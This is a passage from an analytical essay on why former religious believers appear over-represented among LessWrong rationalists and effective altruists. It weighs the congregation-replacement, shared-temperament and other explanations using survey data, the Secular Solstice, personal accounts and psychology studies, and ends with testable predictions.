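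The same reader's second explanation is more interesting for the carry-over view. Many devout people already devote their lives to what they think matters most. A Catholic man who wants to do the most good might become a priest, and a conservative Protestant might reasonably value saving souls above funding malaria nets. Such people need another use for their sense of duty only when they stop believing. This would explain why former believers might join more readily than believers, even though believers are on average more generous.

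Hautala's survey gives this view limited support. Only 27 per cent of respondents agreed that Christians should put evangelism before other causes, and 21 per cent would rather fund 25 missionaries for a year than a charity that would save five lives with the same money. Respondents who leaned towards consequentialism were no more likely to put evangelism first, although non-Christian effective altruists had told Hautala more than once that an eternity in heaven should outweigh everything else. So most churchgoers are not already maximising in the way the reader described. The explanation could still hold for the minority who are. If it does, former seminarians and returned missionaries should be unusually common among EA's former believers. One survey question about past religious work could test this.

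## The view that members seek a replacement for the congregation

A returned missionary who stops believing may lose an outlet for a sense of duty. Church may also have supplied most of their friends, a weekly service, teachers they trusted and a purpose they shared with everyone they knew. The congregation view holds that people who leave a religion still miss these things after they stop missing God, and that they are more likely to join rationalist and effective altruist groups because these offer something similar without a creed. This could apply even to someone who has no interest in predictions about AI and never felt guilty about money.

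### What a congregation provides

The EA Forum writer who grew up partly in Utah describes in detail what a Mormon stands to lose. A ward, the local congregation, has 50 to 100 families, assigned by where they live. Everyone meets on Sunday, and the children meet again on Wednesday. Two members visit each family once a month to check on them. Adults take on jobs they didn't apply for, so a former bishop may look after toddlers. Every fourth summer the teenagers pull handcarts to re-enact the pioneers' journey west. The writer thinks these arrangements produce friendships that people would never have chosen, and that a family moving to a new ward has a community straight away.

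The rationalist and EA counterparts are much looser. The table lists them alongside results from LessWrong's 2023 survey, excluding people who skipped a question. The Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays, serve as the community's canon.

| What leaving a church can cost | Nearest counterpart | LessWrong respondents, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Company every week | Local meetups | 14% went regularly, and 26% had been once or a few times |
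| Neighbours who think alike | Group houses | 12% saw other members in everyday life "all the time" |
| Ritual | Secular Solstice | 18% had ever been to one |
| Teachers and scripture | The Sequences | 59% had read at least half |
| A shared purpose | Effective altruism | 28% counted themselves members |

Far more people read the core rationalist writings than attend the community's gatherings. If LessWrong is a replacement church, most of its members take part by reading rather than by meeting in person.

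The writer from Utah wanted AI safety and similar movements to copy some of what Mormons do, which suggests that these movements don't yet provide what a ward does. The writer was also unsure how far to go, because a tight group limits who can join and because a variety of views matters more when no authority decides the answers. A movement that encourages its members to disagree can't easily offer the comfort of shared beliefs.

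### The Secular Solstice

The clearest attempt to rebuild part of religion is the Secular Solstice, a gathering with songs and stories around 21 December. According to LessWrong's *Secular Solstice*, Raymond Arnold, a user of the site, invented it. About twenty people came to the first one, in New York in December 2011.

Arnold took his family's Christmas Eve as a model. More than twenty relatives would eat together and then sing and tell stories for hours, starting with Santa and Frosty and ending with "Silent Night". He loved the evening but didn't believe the words of the carols, and it bothered him that no songs of equal beauty and standing described things he did believe. He also thought it ridiculous to have such an experience only once a year.

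His solstice kept the order of the family evening. It opened with joke songs based on the stories of the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft, whose alien gods care nothing for people. The group then put out the lights one by one while the songs grew bleaker and people read from the Sequences. After the last reading, by a single candle, they put out the candle and sang about a better future. Later organisers mostly dropped Lovecraft.

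Arnold said the night was meant to honour the people whose work had made winter survivable, from the builders of Stonehenge onwards. It was also meant to help those present face hard facts, such as that 150,000 people die every day. He wanted people who took these ideas seriously to meet and form friendships and families. In later guidance for participants, he wrote that evidence alone doesn't make people absorb some truths, including "You are not alone, and you can do this", and that ritual could help.

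All this sounds like a substitute for church, and Arnold borrowed openly from Christmas. But he still had the family party, and his account is about lacking a version with words he could say sincerely, rather than about losing a congregation.

A blogger friend of Arnold's fits the congregation view better. The blogger could no longer feel at home in religious Judaism and missed Friday nights, when Jews all over the world say the same greeting over the same bread and wine. The blogger thought nothing outside Judaism could match that for decades or centuries, but that the Solstice was one way to get "even a fraction of that feeling". Since 2014 members have also held secular versions of the Passover meal, with several competing scripts.

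LessWrong readers mostly liked Arnold's report of the first evening, which surprised one commenter who had expected half of them to worry about turning into a cult. The commenter feared that people would keep singing a catchy song for tradition's sake after learning that the idea behind it was wrong. Another reader, who had made the same criticism to Catholics, was unsettled to have missed the problem here. Arnold replied that his ritual book would require organisers to reconsider every part each year and to change at least one part that nobody had changed before.

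One of the ritual's enthusiasts already had a congregation. This person was a lay leader in Unitarian Universalism, a liberal denomination with no creed, and planned to try something similar with that congregation.

The event has stayed sombre. In *Rational Magic* (The New Atlantis, 2023), the journalist Tara Isabella Burton recalls a 2018 Solstice in New York at which people lit battery-operated candles and put them out to represent the end of superstitions. One candle would not go out, so the event did not finish in total darkness. The organisers invited everyone to meditate on the finality of death and the non-existence of God, and to place their hope in research that might prolong life. Crossman's invitation, *Boston Secular Solstice 2024* (2024), told newcomers to expect alternating speeches and songs, discussion of death, and social pressure to sing along. Such an evening might appeal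 to people who miss the fellowship of church but seem bleak to those who miss its consolations.

### How many people take part

Most LessWrong readers who answer surveys don't attend the community's gatherings. In *2022 Survey Results*, 61.9 per cent did not attend meetups and 21.0 per cent had been to a Solstice. The 2023 figures were similar, at 60.1 and 17.8 per cent. In both years, 73 per cent said that meeting other members in person was not part of their everyday life.

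An explanation based on face-to-face community can therefore apply to at most two in five respondents, and probably to far fewer, since only one in seven went to meetups regularly. It can't account for much of the share of former believers among LessWrong's readers. If former believers made up 70 per cent of the regulars and 50 per cent of everyone else, they would still make up only about 53 per cent of the whole sample.

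By the same arithmetic, the averages can't refute the view that regulars are seeking a replacement for the congregation. A better test would compare the family religion of regulars with that of people who never attend, though with only 77 regulars it could probably detect a gap of 20 points but not one of 10.

Low attendance is also a poor guide to how many people want company. Many respondents live in places with no meetup or Solstice. One respondent to the 2023 survey pointed out that it asked whether people went to meetups but not whether they were looking for one. Another wrote that the worst thing about LessWrong was not being able to work out how to meet its users in person. Some people find company online, in chat groups that the questions on meetups don't cover.

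Survey respondents also differ from the people who move to Berkeley. The *2023 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2023) invited lurkers and even people who rarely read LessWrong but followed other rationalist blogs. Of those who answered a question about the in-person community in California, 82.5 per cent had never visited it, and only 40 people (8.4 per cent) had spent months or years there. Someone who crosses the country to live with other rationalists presumably wants company more than someone who only reads their essays. If the congregation view is right about anyone, it should be right about those 40 people and others like them, but they are too few to show much about the upbringing of such people.

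A little-noticed question in the 2023 survey bears more directly on this view. It asked people to name the most important community in their life. By the organiser's count, 56 named the rationalists, effective altruism or AI safety, 40 named their family, and five named a church. Most of the 558 respondents gave some other answer or none. So for at least one respondent in ten, these movements hold the place that a congregation holds for a devout person. It is not known how many of the 56 had once belonged to a congregation.

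### What newcomers were looking for

For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Brennan interviewed ten people connected with small groups on the edge of the rationalist community, several of which had become abusive. Brennan concludes that people who come because of the Sequences often want a trusted authority to change how they think and then give them a part in saving humanity, and that they are disappointed to find ordinary people and advice they could have got from a statistics course and a therapy workbook.

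A pastor might once have filled that role, but Brennan traces the wish to more immediate problems. Many members of the groups that went wrong were mentally ill, traumatised or out of work, and transgender members had often lost their families' support. People of any religious background can have these problems.

Mike Blume lived in Benton House, the first rationalist group house, which worked out well. He told Brennan that he had been coming out of a depressed and dysfunctional period. To get up in the morning, he told himself that the lightcone (everything in the future that people alive now could affect) depended on his learning to program. He found housemates and a purpose, much of what the congregation view says people want, but he described recovering from depression rather than from a loss of faith.

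Other newcomers want something more modest. When the 2023 survey asked what would keep people coming back to a rationality dojo, a regular class for practising better thinking, common answers included friends and company, measurable progress on practical problems, a welcome for beginners and a convenient location. Apart from the progress, these would also attract people to an ordinary club such as a climbing gym.

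Burton met a man whose history fits the congregation view more closely, because he left one close community and ended up leading a small group in another. Vogel, as she calls him, was a pastor's son from evangelical homeschooling circles in Kentucky who lost his faith as a teenager. He didn't want to become a minister or go into conservative politics, so he moved to Seattle, worked as a janitor, joined the local rationalists and eventually ran their reading group.

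But he also took up historical European martial arts with a circle of pagans, so rationalism was only one place he looked for company and ideas. He described his loss of faith as a vision of God sacrificed "on the altar of truth", which is about belief more than fellowship. Rationalism didn't satisfy him. He came to want beauty, poetry and myth, and joined the postrationalists, a loose online group of people disillusioned with rationalism or effective altruism.

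Tyler Alterman, a former director of growth at the Centre for Effective Altruism, told Burton that his time there had been like a "vitamin deficiency". He had judged possible friends by whether they would be useful allies in reducing existential risk, and he longed for friendships based on affection. A Mormon ward, by contrast, sends two people to visit every family, whether or not the family is useful to it. Alterman worked near the centre of the movement and still didn't find what a good congregation provides.

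### From rationalism into religion

Some members have turned to religion itself. Leah Libresco Sargeant worked at the Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley organisation that teaches reasoning techniques, and according to Burton she writes regularly about how rationalism led her to her Catholic faith. She told Burton that rationalists called unexplained cravings "pica", after a disorder in which people eat dirt or other things that aren't food, often because their diet lacks something. On this view, people who respond strongly to ritual should ask what they are craving.

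The postrationalists answer that question differently from Sargeant. They have taken up meditation, invented rituals and Tarot. Burton finds that they care about what a practice does for a person and largely set aside whether its claims are true. Sargeant compares this attitude to trying religion as a recreational drug.

These stories are good evidence that some rationalists felt a lack the community didn't fill, but weaker evidence about why anyone joined. Alterman and the postrationalists mostly describe a need they noticed after years in the movement, and the movement's own habits may have caused it. A person could join with no unmet need for ritual, spend several years treating feelings as errors, and then develop one. Sargeant's beliefs also seem to have guided her choice, since if she had only wanted fellowship, she could have joined a congregation that asked her to believe less.

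Conversions of this kind are probably rare among LessWrong's readers. In the 2023 survey, 33 respondents were theists, about 6 per cent of those who gave their religious views, and some of them had presumably always believed. The figure excludes anyone who stopped reading the site after converting.

### People who never had a congregation

Many people who were never religious want friends and a purpose, especially in their twenties in a new city. They can want ritual too. Arnold once brought a friend to his family's Christmas Eve, where they sang carols around a fire. She was amazed, because she had thought this only happened in films, and she left saying she had had no idea Christmas could be so good. She couldn't have been missing a custom she didn't think was real. If people who were never religious want these things as much as former believers do, the wish for community can't explain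 why former believers would be especially common.

A supporter of the congregation view could reply that losing a community is worse than never having had one. Former believers know what they are missing and may have lost most of their friends within a few months. They also have practice at meeting every week and singing with strangers. These points are plausible and should matter most for people who left demanding groups such as the Mormon church.

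Some former believers will have had enough of congregations. A warning about pressure to join in the singing may alarm someone who spent years mouthing hymns, even if it charms someone with no religious past. One participant in a LessWrong discussion of the Solstice was suspicious of any singing in unison, because it is so common outside church that people no longer examine it as they would an openly religious practice. It is unclear whether a strict religious upbringing makes people keener on such an evening or warier of it, and no survey has compared attendance among people with and without a religious past.

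Former believers who mainly want fellowship also have easier options. A Unitarian Universalist church offers hymns, potlucks and help in a crisis, and doesn't require belief in God. Anyone who chooses a website about probability and AI instead must want something else too, such as the arguments. How people arrive fits this. In 2023 the most common route was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction about a scientifically minded Harry, which brought in 28.5 per cent of respondents. Only 11.1 per cent came through a friend, and most of the rest also seem to have arrived through something they read.

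The wish for a congregation therefore better explains why some people stay, move into a group house or help run a Solstice than why they first came. This narrower claim would be fairly easy to check by comparing people who live in the same city and found LessWrong in the same year. If it is right, former believers should have started going to meetups sooner, and gone more often, than those who were never religious.

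## The view that the same temperament leads out of religion and into rationalism

Most newcomers find LessWrong through something they have read. A person who likes following arguments may leave a religion and join the rationalists for that reason, without missing God, a congregation or a story about the end of the world. In different versions of this view, leaving a religion may be good practice for rationalism, one disposition may lead people to do both, or readers of atheist websites may have found LessWrong through them. Some members lost their faith after they arrived, so the community would include former believers even if it had never attracted any.

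### Leaving a religion as practice

Luke Muehlhauser has told LessWrong readers how he went from evangelical missionary to AI researcher in about four years. His father pastored a small church in Minnesota. Muehlhauser attended a Christian school for 12 years and travelled to China and England as a teenager to tell people about Jesus. At college he began to study what historians knew about Jesus because he wanted to live more like him. He learned that the gospels date from decades after Jesus's death, that their writers were not eyewitnesses, and that they contradict one another. He tried to save his faith by reading five books by Christian philosophers for every atheist one, but gave it up in January 2007, when he was 21.

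He regrets many of his years as a Christian but thinks he learned from them. He had felt God's presence and been sure of it, and he now believes he was completely wrong. He suspects this experience made it easier to change his mind later about free will, ethics and libertarian politics. It also made him curious about how people's beliefs go wrong, which led him to LessWrong. There he read the mathematician I. J. Good's argument that if a machine were smarter than every human, it could design even smarter machines. He spent a week looking up the counterarguments, decided that nothing else he could work on mattered as much, and moved to Berkeley to join the Singularity Institute, which worked on the risks of advanced AI.

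Muehlhauser's story could also support the view that AI futures replace religious hope, since he lost one great purpose and found another. But he says he discovered that he could be happier and more moral without God before he came across Good's argument.

A reader replied that people had learned the same lesson, that one can be confident and wrong, in other ways: Yudkowsky from trying to build an AI that would have been dangerous, the LessWrong contributor Wei Dai from cryptography, and the reader from an ex-girlfriend. If so, losing a religion is only one way to learn it. It could still be the most common way among rationalists, because about a fifth of American adults grew up in a religion and now have none.

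Yudkowsky also left the religion he grew up in, Modern Orthodox Judaism. He has written that, as far as he knows, the only other member of his extended family to leave it was a grand-uncle. Yudkowsky had heard him describe his mother's slow decline as something God had deliberately planned. This surprised Yudkowsky, because in his experience believers credited God with the birth of a healthy baby but avoided thinking about God's part in a stillbirth. The grand-uncle left Judaism not long afterwards.

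In *Avoiding Your Belief's Real Weak Points*, Yudkowsky argues that believers who question their faith tend to pick the points for which they already know a comforting reply. Someone who spontaneously thinks about a really painful point, such as God's killing of the Egyptians' firstborn children, is probably on the way to leaving their religion. *Crisis of Faith* extends this to beliefs in general. People don't know in advance which of their long-held beliefs are false, so they need a test that a belief could either pass or fail. Yudkowsky asks what general strategy a religious person would have to follow to escape their religion, and treats this as the example everyone can imagine.

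The central example in these essays is something former believers have done, so the essays may appeal to them more than to people who have never held a belief that their family and friends depended on. The example could also put off former believers who are tired of thinking about religion.

There is little evidence that leaving a religion improves anyone's reasoning. Muehlhauser was looking back on his own life, and someone else might have concluded from the same experience that clever arguments are dangerous, or that they are unusually good at seeing through error. The LessWrong surveys allow a rough check. In 2011 and 2012, respondents guessed a date, such as the year Isaac Newton published his *Principia*, and said how confident they were. The organiser released most of the individual answers, so anyone could test whether non-believers from committed theist families judged their own accuracy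 better than non-believers from atheist families. However, judging how well one knows a date is much easier than giving up a cherished belief, so finding no difference would not rule out an improvement in reasoning.

### One disposition behind both

People who leave a religion usually have to disagree with their family and friends, while people from a secular home can be atheists without disagreeing with anyone they know. Former believers should therefore be more likely than lifelong atheists to follow an argument even when the people around them disagree.

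Suppose a fifth of all children have this disposition, regardless of upbringing. Among children from religious families, half of those who have it leave the religion, compared with a quarter of those who don't. Out of 1,000 such children, 200 have the disposition and 100 of them leave, while 800 lack it and 200 of them leave. A third of the leavers therefore have the disposition, compared with a fifth of people from secular families. Among American nones, 69 per cent grew up in a religion. If the same were true of the non-believers rationalist groups could recruit, and the groups recruited only those with the disposition, 79 per cent of their members would have grown up in a religion.

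The rates are invented, but the example shows how these groups could have a disproportionate number of former believers even if none of them is looking for a substitute for religion. The result is also nearly the same as the 78 per cent in the earlier example about moral habits, so counting former believers could not distinguish the two explanations.

The disposition atheists mention most often is analytic thinking, the habit of checking one's first intuition. In *Analytic thinking promotes religious disbelief*, Gervais and Norenzayan (2012) found that people who tended to override their first intuitions on reasoning problems were more likely to be non-believers. They also reported four experiments in which subtle prompts to think analytically increased disbelief.

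Later work suggests the effect is smaller. *The Origins of Religious Disbelief* (Gervais, Najle and Caluori, 2021) analysed a nationally representative sample of 1,417 American adults, after excluding 268 who failed an attention check or left questions blank. It measured analytic thinking with nine problems that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants got about three of the nine problems right on average.

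The researchers also asked what participants had seen their parents or other caregivers do as they were growing up, such as going to services and making personal sacrifices for their religion. They theorise that such behaviour shows children that adults really believe what they say. The table shows how strongly each factor predicted disbelief with the others held constant. A value of 0.28 means that people one standard deviation higher on that factor scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on disbelief.

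| Factor | Link with disbelief |
|---|---|
| Social liberalism | 0.44 |
| Few visible signs of belief in the childhood home | 0.28 |
| Analytic thinking | 0.13 |
| Low agreeableness | 0.10 |
| Openness to experience | 0.07 |
| Less inclination to take other people's perspective | 0.05 |
| Feeling secure | −0.02 |

Analytic thinking predicted disbelief less than half as strongly as a childhood with few visible signs of belief did. Social liberalism was a stronger predictor than either, but the study can't show whether liberal views lead to disbelief or follow from it.

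The researchers estimated that someone who had seen the fewest signs of belief in childhood, but was otherwise typical, had a 31 per cent chance of not believing in God. For someone who solved all nine problems and was otherwise typical, the chance was 20 per cent. Their published coefficients imply a chance of roughly 10 per cent for someone typical in every respect. Someone with a perfect score was therefore about twice as likely to disbelieve as a typical person, which matters for a community that attracts people who enjoy such problems.

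The details are less helpful to the view. Among people from homes with the fewest signs of belief, analytic thinking predicted disbelief moderately well (0.26). Among people from the most visibly devout homes, it predicted nothing (−0.01). A group that selected for analytic thinking might therefore end up with fewer members from devout homes, as another invented example shows:

| Non-believers among 1,000 people from each kind of home | Ordinary thinkers | Analytic thinkers |
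|---|---|---|
| Devout home | 100 | 100 |
| Home with few signs of belief | 300 | 500 |
| Share of non-believers from devout homes | 25% | 17% |

This fits the many LessWrong respondents from lukewarm families and the contributor whose synagogue-going relatives turned out not to believe. But the comparison with American nones weakly suggests that LessWrong has slightly more members from strict homes than one would expect. If so, something other than analytic thinking must explain the excess.

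The study measured whether people believed, not whether they had left a religion, so its non-believers include people who never had one. Participants reported both their disbelief and their childhood religion themselves, which may have strengthened the link between the two. Parents may also pass on a tendency towards belief or disbelief genetically, and the researchers could not separate that from the effect of what children saw.

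LessWrong readers may also be too unusual for a national average to describe them. The 2012 survey included a well-known problem about whether a large or a small hospital would more often record days with an unusually high proportion of boys among its births. The answer is the small one, because small samples vary more. 84 per cent of LessWrong respondents got this right, compared with 22 per cent of people in the original study. The figure was 93 per cent for the third of respondents with the strongest ties to the site and 75 per cent for the third with the weakest. Some had probably seen the problem before, so the result may reflect what they had read as well as how they think.

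In PsyPost's *New psychology research identifies a robust predictor of atheism in adulthood*, Gervais says many atheists he meets are convinced that they stopped believing because they are rational and scientifically minded, yet large surveys, including his own, hardly ever find this to be a major predictor. He wonders whether the stories are wrong or the surveys are poorly designed. The stories and the surveys could both be partly right. A person might remember the argument that finally changed their mind but overlook that their parents rarely went to church, which had made the argument easier to accept.

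Indifference to social pressure may matter as much as analytic thinking. The nearest measure Gervais and colleagues had was low agreeableness, which predicted disbelief almost as well as analytic thinking did. In the 2012 LessWrong survey, the 453 people who reported results from an online personality test averaged the 41st percentile for agreeableness and the 61st for openness. Both differences from other test-takers are in the direction the view predicts, but they are small. Scott Alexander, who ran the survey, said he didn't trust these results, partly because people who take online personality tests are not typical. Low agreeableness is also an imperfect measure of independence, since some quarrelsome people still believe what their friends believe.

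A taste for argument can also lead people towards religion. The reader who compared Muehlhauser's lesson with other people's spent about a year studying rationality as a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, then came to think that the God of philosophers such as Leibniz and Aquinas was a less naive idea than atheism. This reader complained that people on LessWrong knew nothing about theism. Leah Libresco Sargeant has said that rationalism led her to Catholicism. These cases are compatible with a shared disposition, because we would expect people who ignore social pressure to sometimes abandon the majority view in an atheist community too. The cases suggest that the disposition makes people willing to change their beliefs, and that what they come to believe depends on where they started and what they read.

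### Atheist websites as a route to LessWrong

LessWrong also appeared when many people were arguing about God online. Jacobin's *Why New Atheism Failed* (2024) says atheism "ruled the internet" in the mid-2000s, as forums multiplied and Sam Harris, Richard Dawkins and Christopher Hitchens published best-selling attacks on religion. Dawkins's *The God Delusion* came out in 2006, the year Overcoming Bias began. One LessWrong commenter says that the internet atheist movement "heavily seeded" the site, and that the movement was partly a reaction by young Christians who had noticed that their churches were ordering them to believe stupid things.

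Scott Alexander's *New Atheism*, on Slate Star Codex, divides the movement's history into two periods. In the first, he remembers, message boards about computer games often had one forum for religion and atheism and another for every other off-topic subject. People wrote long point-by-point replies and relied on huge reference lists, such as one atheist group's index of almost a thousand creationist arguments with a rebuttal to each. Alexander thinks this culture was already declining by 2000. The New Atheists who followed from about 2006 were more political, and spent more time complaining about believers to fellow atheists than arguing with believers. Interest in atheism, measured by web searches, peaked around 2012 and then fell.

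LessWrong's long posts and detailed replies resemble the earlier period more than the later one. People who had enjoyed arguing about carbon dating may have liked a site where they could argue the same way about probability or the mind. Alexander doesn't make this connection himself.

The surveys give a partial count of people who came by this route. In *2011 Survey Results* (2011), 259 of the 1,090 respondents had found LessWrong through a blog, and 134 of them named it. The most common answer was *Common Sense Atheism*, the blog of Muehlhauser, a former believer, with 18 people, followed by Hacker News with 11. In 2012, 20 people named *Common Sense Atheism*, seven named Libresco Sargeant's blog *Unequally Yoked*, and four named RationalWiki, a site that debunks religion and pseudoscience. Together they made up 2.6 per cent of that year's sample. The true share was certainly higher, because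 many people didn't name a blog and others will have heard about LessWrong from a friend they had met on an atheist forum.

But many people on atheist websites had never been religious, so recruiting from those sites would raise the share of former believers only if former believers were especially common there. The first LessWrong survey, in 2009, gives little evidence that the site began as a place for people who had left strict churches. Of 166 respondents, 24 (14.5 per cent) came from extremely religious families and 54 (32.5 per cent) from non-religious or explicitly atheist ones. Among Americans with no religious affiliation today, 17 per cent grew up in a very or extremely religious household.

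If internet atheism had supplied most of the former believers, their share of survey respondents should have fallen after the movement collapsed. But the share from theist families was 59.9 per cent in 2011, near the movement's peak, and 60.3 per cent in 2023, when most respondents were fairly recent arrivals. Atheist websites probably helped LessWrong grow in its early years, and may have shaped its attitude to religion, but they can't explain why the proportion has barely changed.

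### Faith lost through LessWrong

Others besides the economics student who read Overcoming Bias as a serious Christian have lost their faith partly through rationalist writing. One LessWrong user doubted that the site had made many atheists, because Yudkowsky mostly takes atheism for granted in his essays, and asked any such people to reply. Several did. One named two essays that had been instrumental. Another thought LessWrong had perhaps only sped up a loss of faith that was inevitable. Someone answered that timing can matter a great deal, since a person who leaves a few years later may have a spouse and children in the religion and risk losing contact with them.

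A former Mormon in the same discussion explained which ideas had helped. One was that defenders of other religions and of homeopathy could make their claims look true with the same methods that defenders of Mormonism used. Another was that evidence should be considered cumulatively. This person used to weigh each objection alone against every reason for believing.

Suppose a believer is 95 per cent sure that their religion is true, which is odds of 19 to 1, and meets five independent objections, each twice as likely to arise if the religion is false as if it is true. Each objection should halve the odds, so after five the odds are 19 to 32 and the believer should be about 37 per cent sure. A believer who instead returns to 95 per cent after each objection never falls below 90 per cent, however many objections they meet.

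A commenter in *I was raised by devout Mormons, AMA* had a similar experience. A cousin recommended *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* during the commenter's last year of high school. The commenter was preparing for a mission when a bishop assigned them a talk on the importance of sharing one's beliefs. While writing it, they realised that they were in the church mainly because people expected them to be. They then read Yudkowsky's essays and devised a final test using a blessing that Mormons can receive, usually in their late teens, which is supposed to contain God's predictions for their life. The elder who gave the blessing first chatted with the commenter for half an hour about hobbies and plans, and the only specific predictions seemed to come from that conversation.

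This person now works in biotechnology in the hope of ending death from ageing, and thinks that growing up among people who took survival after death for granted very probably shaped that goal. So even someone who lost their faith through rationalist writing may have kept a religious hope. The person who started the thread gave up Mormonism after moving out and living alone for a few months, and doesn't credit LessWrong with the change.

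Such cases can raise the number of former believers in the community even if it attracts none. Suppose a website's first 100 readers are 40 former believers, 40 people who were never religious and 20 current believers. Over the next two years, half of the current believers lose their faith and the other half stop reading. The site now has 50 former believers and 40 never-religious readers. Former believers have risen from 50 to 56 per cent of its non-believers, although no more of them have joined.

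The early surveys fit this view to some extent. A reader analysed 822 responses to the 2011 survey and measured each respondent's ties to LessWrong by combining their time in the community, their karma (points that other users award) and how much of Yudkowsky's writing they had read. People with stronger ties were more likely to be atheists and gave a lower probability that God exists. The pattern remained when the reader left out time in the community, so it is less likely to be explained by the earliest members being more sceptical. But believers may have read and posted less because they disliked what they found.

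The same analysis found no difference in family religion between people with strong and weak ties. If leaving a religion made people especially suited to rationalism, one might expect those from religious families to read and post more. The lack of a difference is mild evidence against both the practice and shared-disposition explanations, though either factor could affect who arrives without affecting how involved they become.

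People who lost their faith after joining LessWrong probably account for only a small part of the site's former believers. Suppose that 60 per cent of its non-believers would be former believers if this group were left out. To raise that share to 65 per cent, the group would have to make up about one in eight of all the site's non-believers. That would require a steady supply of religious newcomers, but only 3.5 per cent of survey respondents in 2011, and about 6 per cent in 2023, were theists.

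## Where the explanations predict different things

The explanations make different predictions about which former believers join these communities, when they left their religion, and what they do after joining. Several of the explanations can account for nearly the same number of former believers, so a more accurate count would not show why they joined.

Few supporters of these views have stated them precisely enough to be proved wrong. The table lists what each view seems to imply, and a supporter might dispute some of the entries.

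| | No special draw | AI futures replace religion | Moral habits carry over | Congregation replaced | Shared temperament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People from devout homes, compared with lukewarm ones | No excess | Excess | Excess | Excess if the church was close-knit | Depends on the trait |
| People from churches that preach about the end times | No excess | Large excess | Excess only if the church also demanded sacrifice | Excess only if the church was also close-knit | No excess |
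| When members left religion | At the usual age, mostly before joining | Shortly before joining | Before joining, and fairly recently | Shortly before joining | Before or after joining |
| Worry about AI, compared with never-religious members | Same | More | Same, but more action | Same | Same |
| Staying and taking part | Same | More work on AI | More giving | More meetups, longer stays | Same, or more reading and debate |

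### Devout homes

In a May 2025 survey by Pew Research Center (2025), 5 per cent of Americans said they grew up in an extremely religious household and 27 per cent in a very religious one. Among Americans who now have no religion, about 17 per cent grew up in a very or extremely religious household. These figures imply that roughly 15 per cent of people from very or extremely religious households now have no religion, compared with 36 per cent of everyone else.

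Leaving religion is evidently harder for people raised in devout homes, so those who do may be unusual. If independence of mind leads people out of religion and into rationalism, those who left religion after a devout upbringing should be very independent-minded and over-represented among members. They should be under-represented if analytic thinking is the cause, because it didn't predict disbelief among people from the most visibly devout homes in the national study by Gervais and his colleagues.

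LessWrong's 2023 figures show a possible small excess of people from committed theist families. This is slight evidence against the analytic-thinking explanation and the view that there is no special draw. It doesn't help to choose among the other explanations, because they all allow for one.

This comparison can easily mislead, because surveys may divide families differently. In the 2009 LessWrong survey, 14.5 per cent of respondents came from extremely religious families, nearly three times Pew's 5 per cent. But if LessWrong's "extremely religious" covers everyone Pew would count as very or extremely religious, the 14.5 per cent should be compared with 32 per cent of Americans, or with 17 per cent of nones, and the excess disappears.

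### Churches that preach about the end times

Only the view that AI futures replace religious ones predicts that a church's teaching about the end of history will make its former members overrepresented in these communities. The surveys don't separate churches that preach about the end of history from those that don't, but many that do are Protestant, so a large overrepresentation should raise the ratio of former Protestants to former Catholics.

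Former Protestants do not appear to be overrepresented relative to former Catholics in these communities. On Pew's figures, 10.1 per cent of American adults were raised Protestant and are now unaffiliated, and 7.2 per cent were raised Catholic and are now unaffiliated, so Protestants should make up about 58 per cent of the two groups combined. The Survey Center on American Life's *The Decline of Religion in American Family Life* gives slightly different shares for 2019 (50 per cent raised Protestant and 29 per cent Catholic), which would raise the expected figure to 61 per cent. The actual figure was 58 per cent among LessWrong respondents in 2023 and 59 per cent among ACX readers in 2025.

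If half of the former Protestants came from end-times churches and joined at twice the rate of everyone else, Protestants would make up 68 per cent of the combined group. The surveys are evidence against an effect that large, but they are not decisive, because many respondents live outside the United States, where the balance between Protestants and Catholics is different, and the figures include some people who still believe. A smaller effect, or one confined to a few small denominations, could easily go unnoticed.

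Former Orthodox Jews would make a better test. Orthodox communities are close-knit and strict, but they generally preach less about an imminent end than many evangelical churches do. Former Orthodox Jews should be as over-represented as former evangelicals if members want a replacement for the congregation, but not if members want a replacement for the end-times story. Twelve of the 47 Jewish respondents to LessWrong's 2023 survey reported an Orthodox background, which looks high for a minority within American Judaism. But some of the 12 may have had Orthodox grandparents and secular parents.

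### When members left

If these communities hold no special attraction for former believers, members should have left religion at the same ages as other people. According to Religion News Service, only about a fifth of former Mormons in a representative sample were older than 25 when they left, and people who leave other churches also tend to leave in their late teens and early twenties. Respondents to LessWrong's 2023 survey were 30.5 years old on average and had been in the community for an average of 6 years, so they found it at 24 or 25 on average. Even without a special attraction, then, most former believers should have left religion a few years before they joined.

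If members are replacing a story or a congregation, the gap between leaving religion and finding LessWrong should be shorter than chance would produce. One way to test this is to pair leaving and joining ages at random and compare the gaps with the real ones. Suppose three members left religion at 17, 20 and 24, and found LessWrong at 19, 22 and 26. Their real gaps are all two years, while pairing every leaving age with every joining age gives an average gap of 3.8 years, regardless of which came first. A proper test would use hundreds of members and shuffle only among people of about the same age, because someone who left a church in 1990 couldn't have found LessWrong until 2009.

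A short gap between leaving a religion and finding rationalism could also have a common cause. A student who spends a year questioning everything may leave a religion and discover a rationalist blog a few months later.

No survey provides the dates, and the published life stories include people who left religion before, during and after their discovery of rationalism.

Researchers already have a better source in the welcome threads for LessWrong newcomers, which ran from at least December 2011 to January 2017 and are linked from *Tell Your Rationalist Origin Story*. Many people presumably introduced themselves soon after arriving, so they had had less time to reshape their story to fit the community's. Researchers could record whether each person mentions a past religion, says when they left it, or still believes. This would show how common each sequence is among people who raise the subject,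 but not how common former believers are, because a newcomer who doesn't mention religion may still have had one.

### Worry about AI

This prediction could be tested soonest, because the 2025 ACX file already contains both religious background and opinion on existential risk from AI. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* reports the answers to the two questions separately. On AI risk, 43 per cent of readers were somewhat or extremely worried, 35 per cent were not very or not at all worried, and the rest were neutral. Nobody seems to have published a cross-tabulation of the two questions.

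About 5,500 of the responses are public. If 77 per cent of those are from non-believers, and 70 per cent of the non-believers have a Christian or Jewish background, the comparison would be between roughly 3,000 people with such a background and 1,250 without. A sample of this size would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of about 5 percentage points in the share who are worried.

However, the loose question about background would make a real difference look smaller. Suppose 49 per cent of former believers are worried about AI, compared with 41 per cent of other non-believers. If 60 per cent of the non-believers with a Christian or Jewish background once believed, and 10 per cent of the rest did, the two background groups would be 46 and 42 per cent worried. The 8-point gap would shrink to 4 points, which the survey would probably not detect.

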